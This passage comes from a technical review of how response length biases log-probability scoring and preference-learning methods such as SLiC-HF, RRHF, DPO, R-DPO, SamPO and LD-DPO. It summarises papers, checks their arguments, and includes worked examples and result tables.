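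Shi and colleagues also tested log-probability as a sign of quality, by accepting every answer that scored above a threshold. The accuracy of these judgements rose quickly as they raised the threshold to −2.5, improved little beyond that, and fell above −1 because the test rejected many correct answers. They conclude that log-probability is better for excluding very poor responses than for finding the best one. Any test rejects good answers if its threshold is strict enough, so the drop above −1 doesn't by itself show that the most probable answers are worse. In a more direct test, they kept 25 of 100 samples per problem, choosing either the most probable answers or answers with different meanings. The probability-based sets contained a correct answer for 92 per cent of problems, and the varied sets for up to 95 per cent.

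### Proteins

The same question arises for models of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (Truong and Bepler, 2025) presents PoET-2, which predicts a protein one amino acid at a time. Each amino acid is a single token, so the token count doesn't depend on the choice of tokenizer. Researchers use such models to judge mutations by subtracting the log-probability of the natural protein from that of the mutated one. They take a higher result as a sign that the mutant still works.

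Some mutations change a protein's length by inserting or deleting amino acids. In a sample of random protein families, Truong and Bepler found that log-probability fell roughly linearly with length, by 1.96 nats per amino acid, and that length explained about 75 per cent of its variance. At that rate, deleting three amino acids makes a protein about 360 times as probable, whether or not it still functions. They therefore add 1.96 times the length to every log-probability. This is the same kind of correction as the word reward in machine translation, and is equivalent to an unconditional correction whose background model depends only on length.

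The adjustment improved predictions on a benchmark of laboratory measurements, where the best constant would have been 2.1. It slightly worsened predictions on a benchmark of mutations in patients, where the best constant was between 0.90 and 1.20. One reason may be that the slope comes from comparing unrelated proteins of very different lengths, while a mutant usually differs from its natural version by a few amino acids at particular places.

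Truong and Bepler suspect that training leaves the end token's probability too high at early positions, as Sountsov and Sarawagi argued for translation. They may be right, but the slope isn't evidence for this. A perfectly trained model would also lose log-probability with every amino acid, because real proteins are hard to predict. A loss of 1.96 nats per amino acid is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely amino acids, out of 20.

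### Confidence in a generated answer

Some systems report a response's probability as the model's confidence in it, and they too must choose between the total and the average log-probability. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models learned from their training data, uses the exponential of the average to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. The total makes long answers look uncertain, but the average can be high even when an answer contains a doubtful fact, if the other words are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains a year to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each. The averaged score is 0.79. Adding 40 more tokens at 0.99 raises it to 0.95, although the probability of the year is still 0.1.

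## Using response probability as a model of human preference, 2023

In 2023, several research groups trained chatbots on people's choices by scoring each response with the chatbot's own log-probability. This makes sense if people's preferences behave like probabilities. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) worked out what this assumption implies and showed that it fails when responses differ in length.

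### Implicit preference distributions

An annotator is a person who compares responses for a training dataset. Dumoulin and colleagues suppose that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution p\*, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The annotator prefers A to B with probability

p\*(A) / (p\*(A) + p\*(B))

This is the Luce choice rule, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry rule with log-probabilities as scores. If p\* gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the annotator picks the first over the second with probability 2/3, and the first over the third with probability 6/7.

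The idea comes from earlier psychology experiments in which people repeatedly chose between a current item and a new one, and the one they chose became the current item. If people follow the rule, the items they keep eventually form a sample from their implicit distribution.

The first theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues concerns a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and learns from pairwise choices through the Bradley–Terry rule. If annotators follow the Luce rule, the best possible reward model has

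r(y) = log p\*(y) + C

where the constant C is the same for every response. To see why, note that the loss is lowest when the predicted odds for every pair equal the annotator's actual odds. This requires r(A) − r(B) = log p\*(A) − log p\*(B), so r(A) − log p\*(A) must equal r(B) − log p\*(B). Since this holds for every pair, the difference between r and log p\* never changes.

A language model's log-probability can serve as r, replacing the reward model. The language model's probabilities and those of p\* both add up to 1, so C must be zero and the best possible language model is p\*. Training on comparisons would then produce a model that generates each response with the same probability as the annotator's implicit distribution. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which any two responses may appear as a pair.

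### Why the rule favours short sentences

If an annotator's implicit distribution is a language model that almost always writes long sentences, the Luce rule usually predicts that the annotator will prefer short sentences, even though one would expect a preference for long ones.

For example, suppose the model's tokens have an average surprisal of 3.5 nats. A 35-token sentence has 20 more tokens than a 15-token sentence, which lowers its log-probability by 70 nats. The model can make up for this only by giving the end token a surprisal above 70 nats after the 15th token, which means a probability below 4 × 10⁻³¹. Training on long sentences lowers the probability of an early end token, but once that probability reaches one in a million, it adds only about a millionth of a nat to the training loss at that position, so lowering it further has almost no effect on the loss.

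The Luce rule therefore favours short sentences even though the model almost never writes them. (If the model gave short sentences a probability of exactly zero, the Luce rule would never choose them.) Dumoulin and colleagues consider this an unrealistic description of people. An annotator shouldn't prefer short responses just because there are fewer possible short responses than long ones.

They propose a length-normalised version of the rule, which replaces each probability p\*(y) with p\*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the Bradley–Terry rule with average log-probabilities as scores. In terms of perplexity, the probability of preferring A is

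perplexity of B / (perplexity of A + perplexity of B)

The 3-token and 100-token responses in the first section had perplexities of 2.23 and 1.67. Under the length-normalised rule, an annotator would choose the shorter response 43 per cent of the time, whereas under the raw rule they would almost always choose it.

### The sentence-length experiment

Dumoulin and colleagues tested both rules with language models in place of human annotators. They trained three Transformers on the One Billion Words Benchmark, a collection of separate sentences. The first model learned from sentences of fewer than 50 tokens, the second from sentences of at most 20, and the third from sentences of 30 to 50.

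They then sampled sentences from the first model and sorted them into short (at most 20 tokens), medium (21 to 29) and long (30 or more). For every pair of sentences from different groups, they calculated how likely each synthetic annotator was to prefer the shorter one. The table gives the averages.

| Annotator's training sentences | Short over medium, raw | Short over medium, normalised | Short over long, raw | Short over long, normalised | Medium over long, raw | Medium over long, normalised |
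|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 0.9094 | 0.4042 | 0.9928 | 0.3621 | 0.9175 | 0.4554 |
| Short only | 0.9906 | 0.9540 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9945 | 0.9783 |
| Long only | 0.9190 | 0.2489 | 0.9729 | 0.0533 | 0.7873 | 0.1575 |

Under the raw rule, all three annotators favour the shorter sentence in every comparison. Even the annotator trained only on long sentences picks a short sentence over a long one with probability 0.9729. Length normalisation reduces this probability to 0.0533, which is consistent with the long sentences that model writes.

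For the annotator trained on all lengths, normalisation lowers the same figure from 0.9928 to 0.3621, so the rule now slightly favours long sentences. This is probably because later tokens tend to be easier to predict, which raises the average log-probability of a longer text. If the gap in average log-probability were the same for every pair, it would be about 0.57 nats per token. It isn't clear that the figure should be 0.5, because this annotator's distribution need not treat all lengths equally.

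The value of 1.0000 for the annotator trained on short sentences requires a gap of roughly 10 nats per token under the normalised rule. This model had never seen a sentence continue past the 20th token, so it probably gave the later tokens of long sentences extremely low probabilities. Its preference for short sentences may therefore partly reflect how badly it predicts unfamiliar text.

### A family of choice rules

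The second theorem shows that training can recover an implicit distribution under many rules besides Luce's. It covers any rule that scores a response by

f(y) · log p(y) + g(y)

and applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores. Here f must be positive, and f and g can depend on the response. The raw rule has f(y) = 1 and g(y) = 0. The length-normalised rule has f(y) = 1/|y| and g(y) = 0. Direct Preference Optimization also fits this form, with a g that depends on a reference model.

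If the annotator and the model use the same f and g, the best possible model is again p\*. The proof starts as before, with the two sets of scores differing by at most a constant C. This gives

p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(C / f(y))

where p(y) is the trained model's probability. If C were positive, p\*(y) would exceed p(y) for every response the model can produce, so the two distributions couldn't both add up to 1. The same argument rules out a negative C, so C is zero and the distributions are equal.

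Under the length-normalised rule, adding a constant C to every average log-probability leaves the pairwise predictions unchanged but multiplies the probability of a T-token response by e^(CT). With C = −0.1, the log-probability of a 100-token response falls by 10 nats and that of a 300-token response by 30, so the ratio between their probabilities changes by a factor of about 500 million. Real training data can leave C undetermined, because a model could make this change to every response in the data and compensate by raising the probabilities of responses outside it. Under the raw rule, adding a constant to every log-probability multiplies all these probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

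The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every pair of responses can appear in the data. In their experiments on sentences, Dumoulin and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁴ sequences of 50 tokens. They note that practical training also constrains the model to stay close to its starting point.

### When the annotator and the model follow different rules

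Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "annotator misspecification" for an unintended mismatch between how annotators choose and how the training method assumes they choose. The mismatch can have a very large effect on response length, and whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the kind of mismatch.

Suppose an annotator follows the length-normalised rule and is indifferent between a 20-token response and a 200-token response because both average −0.5 nats per token. A model trained with the raw rule must give both responses the same total probability. If there are e¹⁰ responses like the short one and e¹⁰⁰ like the long one, the model is e⁹⁰ (about 10³⁹) times as likely to write a long response as a short one.

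Now suppose the annotator follows the raw rule and the model is trained with the length-normalised one. Under the annotator's distribution, the two responses have total log-probabilities of −10 and −100, a difference of 90 nats. To match this, the model needs a difference of 90 nats per token. The 200-token response would then need a total log-probability of −18,000 or lower, so training would push the model strongly towards short responses.

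A mismatch can also arise when annotators have different tastes. In another experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues drew half of the choices from the annotator trained on short sentences and half from the one trained on long sentences, both of which used the length-normalised rule. They then trained the all-lengths model on these choices as if they came from one person. After this training, it wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did.

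The figures in the table help to explain this. A medium sentence beats a short one about 40 per cent of the time and a long one about 57 per cent of the time, averaged over the two annotators. Neither annotator favours medium sentences, but training on their combined choices does little to discourage them. When the choices came from a single annotator whose distribution was an equal mixture of the short and long models, the trained model correctly wrote mostly short and long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues also tried to separate the two annotators' preferences without knowing who had made each choice, which worked in a simple one-dimensional example but failed for sentences.

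### How fitting total probabilities can lengthen responses

The raw rule predicts a preference for short responses, but training with it can make a model write longer ones. Xu and colleagues show this for people who care only about which idea a response expresses. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that takes about ten words to express, and 40 per cent prefer one that takes about a thousand. The longer idea has far more possible wordings.

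Under the raw rule, a model fitted to these choices gives each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times the probability of each wording of the other idea. If the popular idea has 10 wordings and the other, longer idea has n, the model expresses the popular idea with probability 15 / (15 + n). This is 60 per cent when n is 10, 13 per cent when n is 100 and 1.5 per cent when n is 1,000.

The two effects of the raw rule are compatible. When the probabilities are fixed, the rule predicts that people will reject long responses, because each one has a low probability. Training the probabilities to match people's choices has to raise each long response's probability to near that of a short one, and this shifts total probability toward long responses because there are many more of them.

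Xu and colleagues prove their result for a simplified model in which all wordings of an idea are equally probable. A real model could assign higher probability to a few wordings of the longer idea, which would weaken the effect.

### Two early training losses

SLiC-HF and RRHF, both published in 2023, trained language models on comparisons without a reference model. SLiC-HF used total log-probabilities, and RRHF used averages.

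Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. For a preferred summary A and a rejected summary B, the main part of their loss is

max(0, δ − log p(A) + log p(B))

The margin δ is 1 nat, so the loss is zero once A's log-probability is at least 1 nat above B's. Until then, training on the pair pushes A's probability up and B's down with constant strength. A second term rewards the model for giving a high probability to a good summary, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

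Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, trained chatbots on several ranked responses to each prompt. For every pair, their ranking loss is

max(0, average log-probability of B − average log-probability of A)

This loss has no margin, so it is zero whenever the preferred response has the higher average. RRHF also trains the model to imitate the highest-ranked response.

In this example, both responses average −1 nat per token.

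| | SLiC-HF loss | RRHF ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response has 40 tokens, rejected has 20 | 21 | 0 |
| Preferred response has 20 tokens, rejected has 40 | 0 | 0 |

With total log-probabilities, a pair affects training only when people preferred the longer response. The same imbalance arises when the Bradley–Terry rule saturates.

When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that the model had trouble with the summaries in the comparison data because other models had written them. The imbalance in the loss could also explain the increase. Length levelled off when they trained on pairs of the model's own samples, ranked by a separate model.

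| Training method | Average words per summary |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.6 |
| Imitating summaries that people preferred | 31.2 |
| SLiC-HF on pairs from the model's own samples | 37.5 to 38.6 |
| SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons, best version | 41.0 |

The loss can't be responsible for all of the increase in length, because training the model only to imitate the preferred summaries also made its summaries longer. This suggests that people had tended to choose longer ones. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, raters still preferred SLiC-HF's to the original model's.

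Yuan and colleagues used data from Anthropic to test how often the response people preferred had the higher average log-probability. Before RRHF training, the figure was 45.1 per cent for both LLaMA and Alpaca, slightly worse than guessing. After RRHF training, it rose to 61.75 per cent for Alpaca. The separate reward model that supplied the rankings for RRHF reached 68.5 per cent. Training can therefore make average log-probability somewhat predictive of people's choices.

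In a human evaluation, RRHF did about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses. SLiC-HF and RRHF used different tasks and data, so their results don't show whether total or average log-probabilities work better. SimPO, a 2024 method, combined average log-probabilities with a margin.

### Do human choices fit either rule?

Choices alone can't show whether people follow the raw rule or the length-normalised one. Suppose a set of Bradley–Terry scores perfectly predicts people's choices among a finite set of responses. Under either rule, one can convert these scores into an implicit distribution, and the two distributions differ but predict the same choices. Testing the rules requires separate evidence about the implicit distribution, such as what annotators themselves would write.

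Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether a language model's probabilities predict human choices. In random samples of 1,000 pairs per dataset, they measured how often the preferred response had the higher total log-probability, and how often it had the higher average log-probability. The table shows the range across 14 models, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

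| Source of the preferences | Higher total | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dataset, choices by paid workers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford dataset, votes on Reddit comments | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| Alpaca Farm, several human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |

The total did worse than guessing on all three datasets, and the average was mostly close to 50 per cent. On the Stanford dataset, the results also varied between parts of the data. In the training portion, the average agreed with the votes 56 to 60 per cent of the time, but the total still agreed only about 35 per cent of the time.

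The total's accuracy barely differs between models, from GPT-2 to much stronger systems with 7 billion parameters. This is probably because the shorter response usually has the higher total, whichever model computes it. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers this accuracy. In one pair from the Anthropic data, annotators preferred a reply of about 150 words on internet privacy services to "You're welcome," but the short reply's log-probability was 457.6 nats higher.

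These results are evidence against using an ordinary language model as a stand-in for people's implicit distribution. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the preferred responses, which should bring them closer to what people like, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. This didn't surprise them, because such training never shows the model which responses are worse. They also question whether accuracy based on length-normalised probabilities means much in practice, since nobody knows how to sample responses in proportion to those probabilities.

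Another approach is to estimate the effect of length from people's choices. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for Compar:IA, a French website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each chatbot and separate terms for differences in presentation between the two answers. These terms are estimated from the votes and show how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and in which direction. Each chatbot's score still isn't a pure measure of quality, because it can include anything the presentation terms leave out.

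## What Direct Preference Optimization's reference model cancels, 2023–2026

SLiC-HF and RRHF scored a response by its log-probability under the model in training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in the same year, scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed relative to a frozen copy of the model. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so the large gaps in log-probability between long and short responses cancel. Training then changes the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and these changes add up over the response, so length can affect the scores again.

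### Deriving the loss

DPO simplifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, engineers train a separate reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from a frozen reference model. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

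The average is over responses sampled from π, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to this problem:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

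r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Computing Z(x) exactly would require a sum over every possible response. But β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry rule. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

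−log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

Each of the two terms is a response's implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of its policy ratio. Engineers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or sampling during training.

### What cancels at the start

Training normally begins with π as a copy of π_ref, so every policy ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is zero, whatever the response's length. Every pair therefore has a predicted preference probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 nats.

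If log-probabilities were the scores, the earlier pair from Anthropic's data, in which the rejected reply was "You're welcome," would have a loss of about 458 nats. In DPO, it starts training with the same loss as any other pair.

Rearranging the difference in implicit rewards, called the margin, shows why:

β × ( [log π(A | x) − log π(B | x)] − [log π_ref(A | x) − log π_ref(B | x)] )

The second bracket is the log of the response ratio under the reference model. It stays fixed during training, and subtracting it leaves only the change in the log ratio.

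### Changes that add up over tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

β Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats, which makes each token about 2 per cent more probable. A 200-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 200 × 0.02 = 0.4, and a 400-token response has 0.8. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the longer response a 60 per cent chance of winning, although every token's log-probability rose by the same amount. If every token's log-probability falls by 0.02 instead, the rewards are −0.4 and −0.8, and the shorter response has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

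The table gives the margin for three patterns of change.

| Change in log-probability per token | Preferred has 400 tokens, rejected has 200 | Preferred has 200 tokens, rejected has 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses rise by 0.02 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both responses fall by 0.02 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Preferred rises by 0.02, rejected falls by 0.02 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

In the last row, it makes no difference which response is longer. The sum favours the longer or the shorter response only if the token probabilities in both responses tend to move in the same direction.

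Implicit reward tends to rise with length for text sampled from the trained model, because the expected log-ratio at each position is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive or zero. It tends to fall with length for text sampled from the reference model, because the expected log-ratio is then negative or zero. Preference datasets often contain text from the reference model or from other models. Chen and colleagues cite several reports that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, as in the second row of the table.

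The gradient is also a sum over tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(A | x) − ∇ log π(B | x)]

The weight σ(−margin), which applies equally to both responses, is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. Within the square brackets, a 400-token response contributes 400 terms and a 200-token response 200. The longer response's total gradient is about twice as large if the terms for different tokens point in similar directions, and about 1.4 times as large if the directions are unrelated.

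### Length preferences in data and judges

Models trained with DPO often write longer responses than they did before. The loss may cause this, but people's preference for longer responses could also cause it on its own.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured response lengths in two datasets. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. These differences are small, but DPO can amplify them. If a share q of people prefer A to B, the formula for π\* implies that perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by (q / (1 − q))^(1/β). If 55 per cent of people pick the longer of two responses purely because it is longer, the ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's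 therefore grows by a factor of about 7.4 when β = 0.1.

| β | Factor by which the longer response gains on the shorter |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 55 |

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows this amplification in an experiment where length can hardly be responsible. The researchers added a signature to the end of every response in a dataset and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. Given two otherwise equal responses, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one signed with the favoured kind of name about 73 per cent of the time. After DPO, a model that had initially used both kinds equally often used the favoured kind with probability 0.96.

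Researchers commonly have a strong model such as GPT-4 judge which of two responses is better, which can hide the problem. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. This correlation doesn't prove that responses won because of their length, since better models may also write more.

Some reward models favour longer responses and others favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models chose a correct answer over an incorrect one on GSM8K. DeBERTa chose the correct answer 83.7 per cent of the time when it was verbose and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. Training data could therefore push responses to be longer or shorter, depending on which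 model labelled it.

### A penalty on every token

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the two datasets and sampled 256 responses from each trained model. With ordinary DPO, responses averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer responses, as the amplification formula predicts when people slightly favour length.

Their correction, often called R-DPO, subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is a constant. Repeating the derivation with this reward adds a term to the margin inside the sigmoid:

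α|A| − α|B|

If A is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. With α = 0.01, a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200, the term is +2 and the weight on the gradient starts at 0.12. If the lengths are swapped, the term is −2 and the weight starts at 0.88. The term is the word reward from machine translation with its sign reversed. The correction is strong, since at the optimum with β = 0.1, each extra 100 tokens divide a response's probability by a further factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

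The penalty brought lengths much closer to those of the original model. To compare quality at equal length, Park and colleagues matched penalised models with a small β to models with β = 0.5 that wrote equally long responses. GPT-4 judged every model's responses against the preferred responses in the data. The penalised models' win rates were higher by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. But a smaller β also lets a model learn more from the comparisons, so the whole gain can't be credited to the length penalty. Penalised and ordinary models with the same β had similar win rates, with no statistically significant differences.

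Ordinary DPO nearly doubled response length within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence from the reference model kept rising. The penalised model improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and responses almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward long responses and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

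They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on the trained models' own responses. They conclude that the implicit reward fails outside its training data, much as a separate reward model can.

At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. A model's log-ratios are positive on average for its own samples, so their sum should grow with length even if the model has learned nothing about length. This would also explain why the correlation appeared in models trained with the penalty. The weak correlation on the dataset is evidence against the idea that DPO always gives long responses higher rewards.

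### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute more of the length bias to the loss. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. This is right only when the tokens in both responses tend to become more probable relative to the reference model. They also argue that an overestimated reward makes a pair contribute more to training, but a larger reward margin reduces the pair's weight in the gradient, so only the greater number of token terms increases its contribution.

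Their method, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter response, picks that many tokens at random from each response, and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the example where every token rises by 0.02, both responses then earn 0.4 and the margin is zero. On average, the result equals the mean log-ratio times the shorter length. (Other developers simply divide the log-ratio by the response's own length, as in *Limite 1B* (2026).)

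To test the diagnosis, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In one set the preferred response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each set and on the full dataset. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
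| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The drop to 40.6 doesn't by itself show a fault in DPO. When the preferred response is always shorter, any method that learns well from the data could produce responses that are too brief. SamPO's recovery to 49.7 is better evidence, because it trained on the same pairs and the difference must come from the loss. Still, SamPO may have weakened a misleading length signal in the data rather than repaired a bias in DPO itself.

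Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on the full datasets. The first two rows of the table below give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. These win rates are adjusted to reduce the effect of the judge's bias toward longer responses. The other two rows show GPT-4's comparisons of each model's responses with those of the model it was trained from.

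| Model and task | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, SamPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, instructions | 372 | 339 | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, instructions | 422 | 375 | 23.2% | 32.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 250 | 113 | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 54 | 70 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

SamPO won more often in all four cases, but its summaries were longer than DPO's. DPO lengthened Tulu's responses from 262 tokens to 372 but barely changed Llama's, which went from 421 to 422. The loss is calculated the same way for both models, so the loss alone can't determine output length. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama's extensive earlier training made its length more stable.

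In a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators accepted 78.2 per cent of responses after training with SamPO and 72.0 per cent after training with DPO. They marked responses only as acceptable or incorrect, so the result is stronger evidence that SamPO is useful than that its explanation of length effects is right.

### Damping the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different diagnosis, which relies directly on the exponential fall of probability with length. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the two derivatives have sizes in the ratio

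p(B | x) / p(A | x)

Suppose the preferred response A has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected response B has −100. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to A's probability is then e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to B's. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly favours raising the probability of long preferred responses.

This doesn't follow, because training changes the model's parameters and not the probabilities directly. A parameter change that raises a log-probability by 0.01 raises the probability by 1 per cent, which is a far smaller absolute amount for A than for B. Multiplying each derivative by its probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability. This cancels the extreme ratio, and the result has the same size for both responses, β × σ(−margin). Liu and colleagues also plot how strongly the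 log-probability gap between the two responses depends on their lengths, but the loss subtracts the same gap as measured under the reference model.

Their method, LD-DPO, may still help, since long responses do contribute more terms. It raises the probability of each token beyond the length of the shorter response to a power c between 0 and 1, and leaves earlier tokens unchanged. Doing this for both models multiplies the log-ratios of the extra tokens by c. Setting c to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. In the example of rising tokens, c = 0.5 reduces the 400-token response's reward from 0.8 to 0.6.

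Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using UltraFeedback. They report that its responses were 10 to 40 per cent shorter than DPO's. LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all six models.

| Method | Tokens per response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 | 38.3% |
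| DPO | 393 | 40.2% |
| R-DPO | 318 | 41.1% |
| SamPO | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO because Liu and colleagues tried values of c from 0.1 to 1 and found a different best value for each model, but list a single penalty strength for R-DPO. In all six settings, LD-DPO's responses to AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than those of the model before preference training, so the method did more than undo DPO's lengthening.

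In another of their experiments, damping only the preferred responses cut this Llama model's average response length by 41 tokens, and damping only the rejected ones cut it by 42. This conflicts with their view that the pull towards long preferred responses is the main cause of verbosity, and that lowering a rejected response's probability may not affect length. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results than c = 0.5. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra text also carries information about what people prefer.

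### Estimating the annotators' taste for length

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO fix the form of the length correction in advance. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the votes. They add a term θ to the margin when the preferred response has some chosen attribute and the rejected one lacks it, and subtract θ in the opposite case. They train θ together with the language model, using either one value for all annotators or a separate value for each.

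They tried this on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. They report that methods aimed at one attribute, such as R-DPO and SamPO, can leave another bias in place or replace one shortcut with another.

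Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can infer from votes how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much they all favour it. If everyone tends to choose longer responses, the votes look the same whether longer responses are better or everyone shares a bias. Their method resolves this ambiguity by starting θ at zero and the language model at the reference model. In practice, training then assigns the shared preference to θ. A developer can also specify how often the trained model should show the attribute. Both approaches require someone to decide how much of the preference for length to keep.

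This makes it difficult to tell how much of the length effect comes from the data and how much from the loss. A successful length correction shows that a preference for length was affecting the model, but that preference could have been reasonable.

### The response ratio remains in the trained model

The reference model cancels the initial response ratio in the loss but not in the trained model's probabilities. To measure the remaining effect, Chen and colleagues counted how often four tuned models gave the preferred response in the Alpaca Farm data the higher probability. They compared this with the accuracy that perfect training would reach, which depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of β values.

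| Model | Higher total | Ceiling, total | Higher average | Ceiling, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

These accuracies are in the same range as those of models without preference training. Part of the reason is that a model can rank a pair correctly by implicit reward but wrongly by probability. Suppose the reference model assigns a long preferred response a log-probability 50 nats lower than that of a short rejected one, β is 0.1, and 90 per cent of people prefer the long response. Perfect training produces an implicit reward margin of log 9, or 2.2, in favour of the long response. Dividing by β gives a gain of 22 nats relative to the short response, so the long response is still 28 nats behind. The implicit rewards now match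 people's choices exactly, but the short response is still about 10¹² times as probable.

Reversing the probability ranking would require a margin above 0.1 × 50 = 5, which means a loss below 0.0067. For the pair with "You're welcome," the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰.

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's data. The loss fell and the margins grew, but at its lowest loss on held-out data, the Pythia model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The models' low accuracy is therefore also due to real training stopping far short of the optimum, where the calculated ceilings on accuracy are mostly above 90 per cent.

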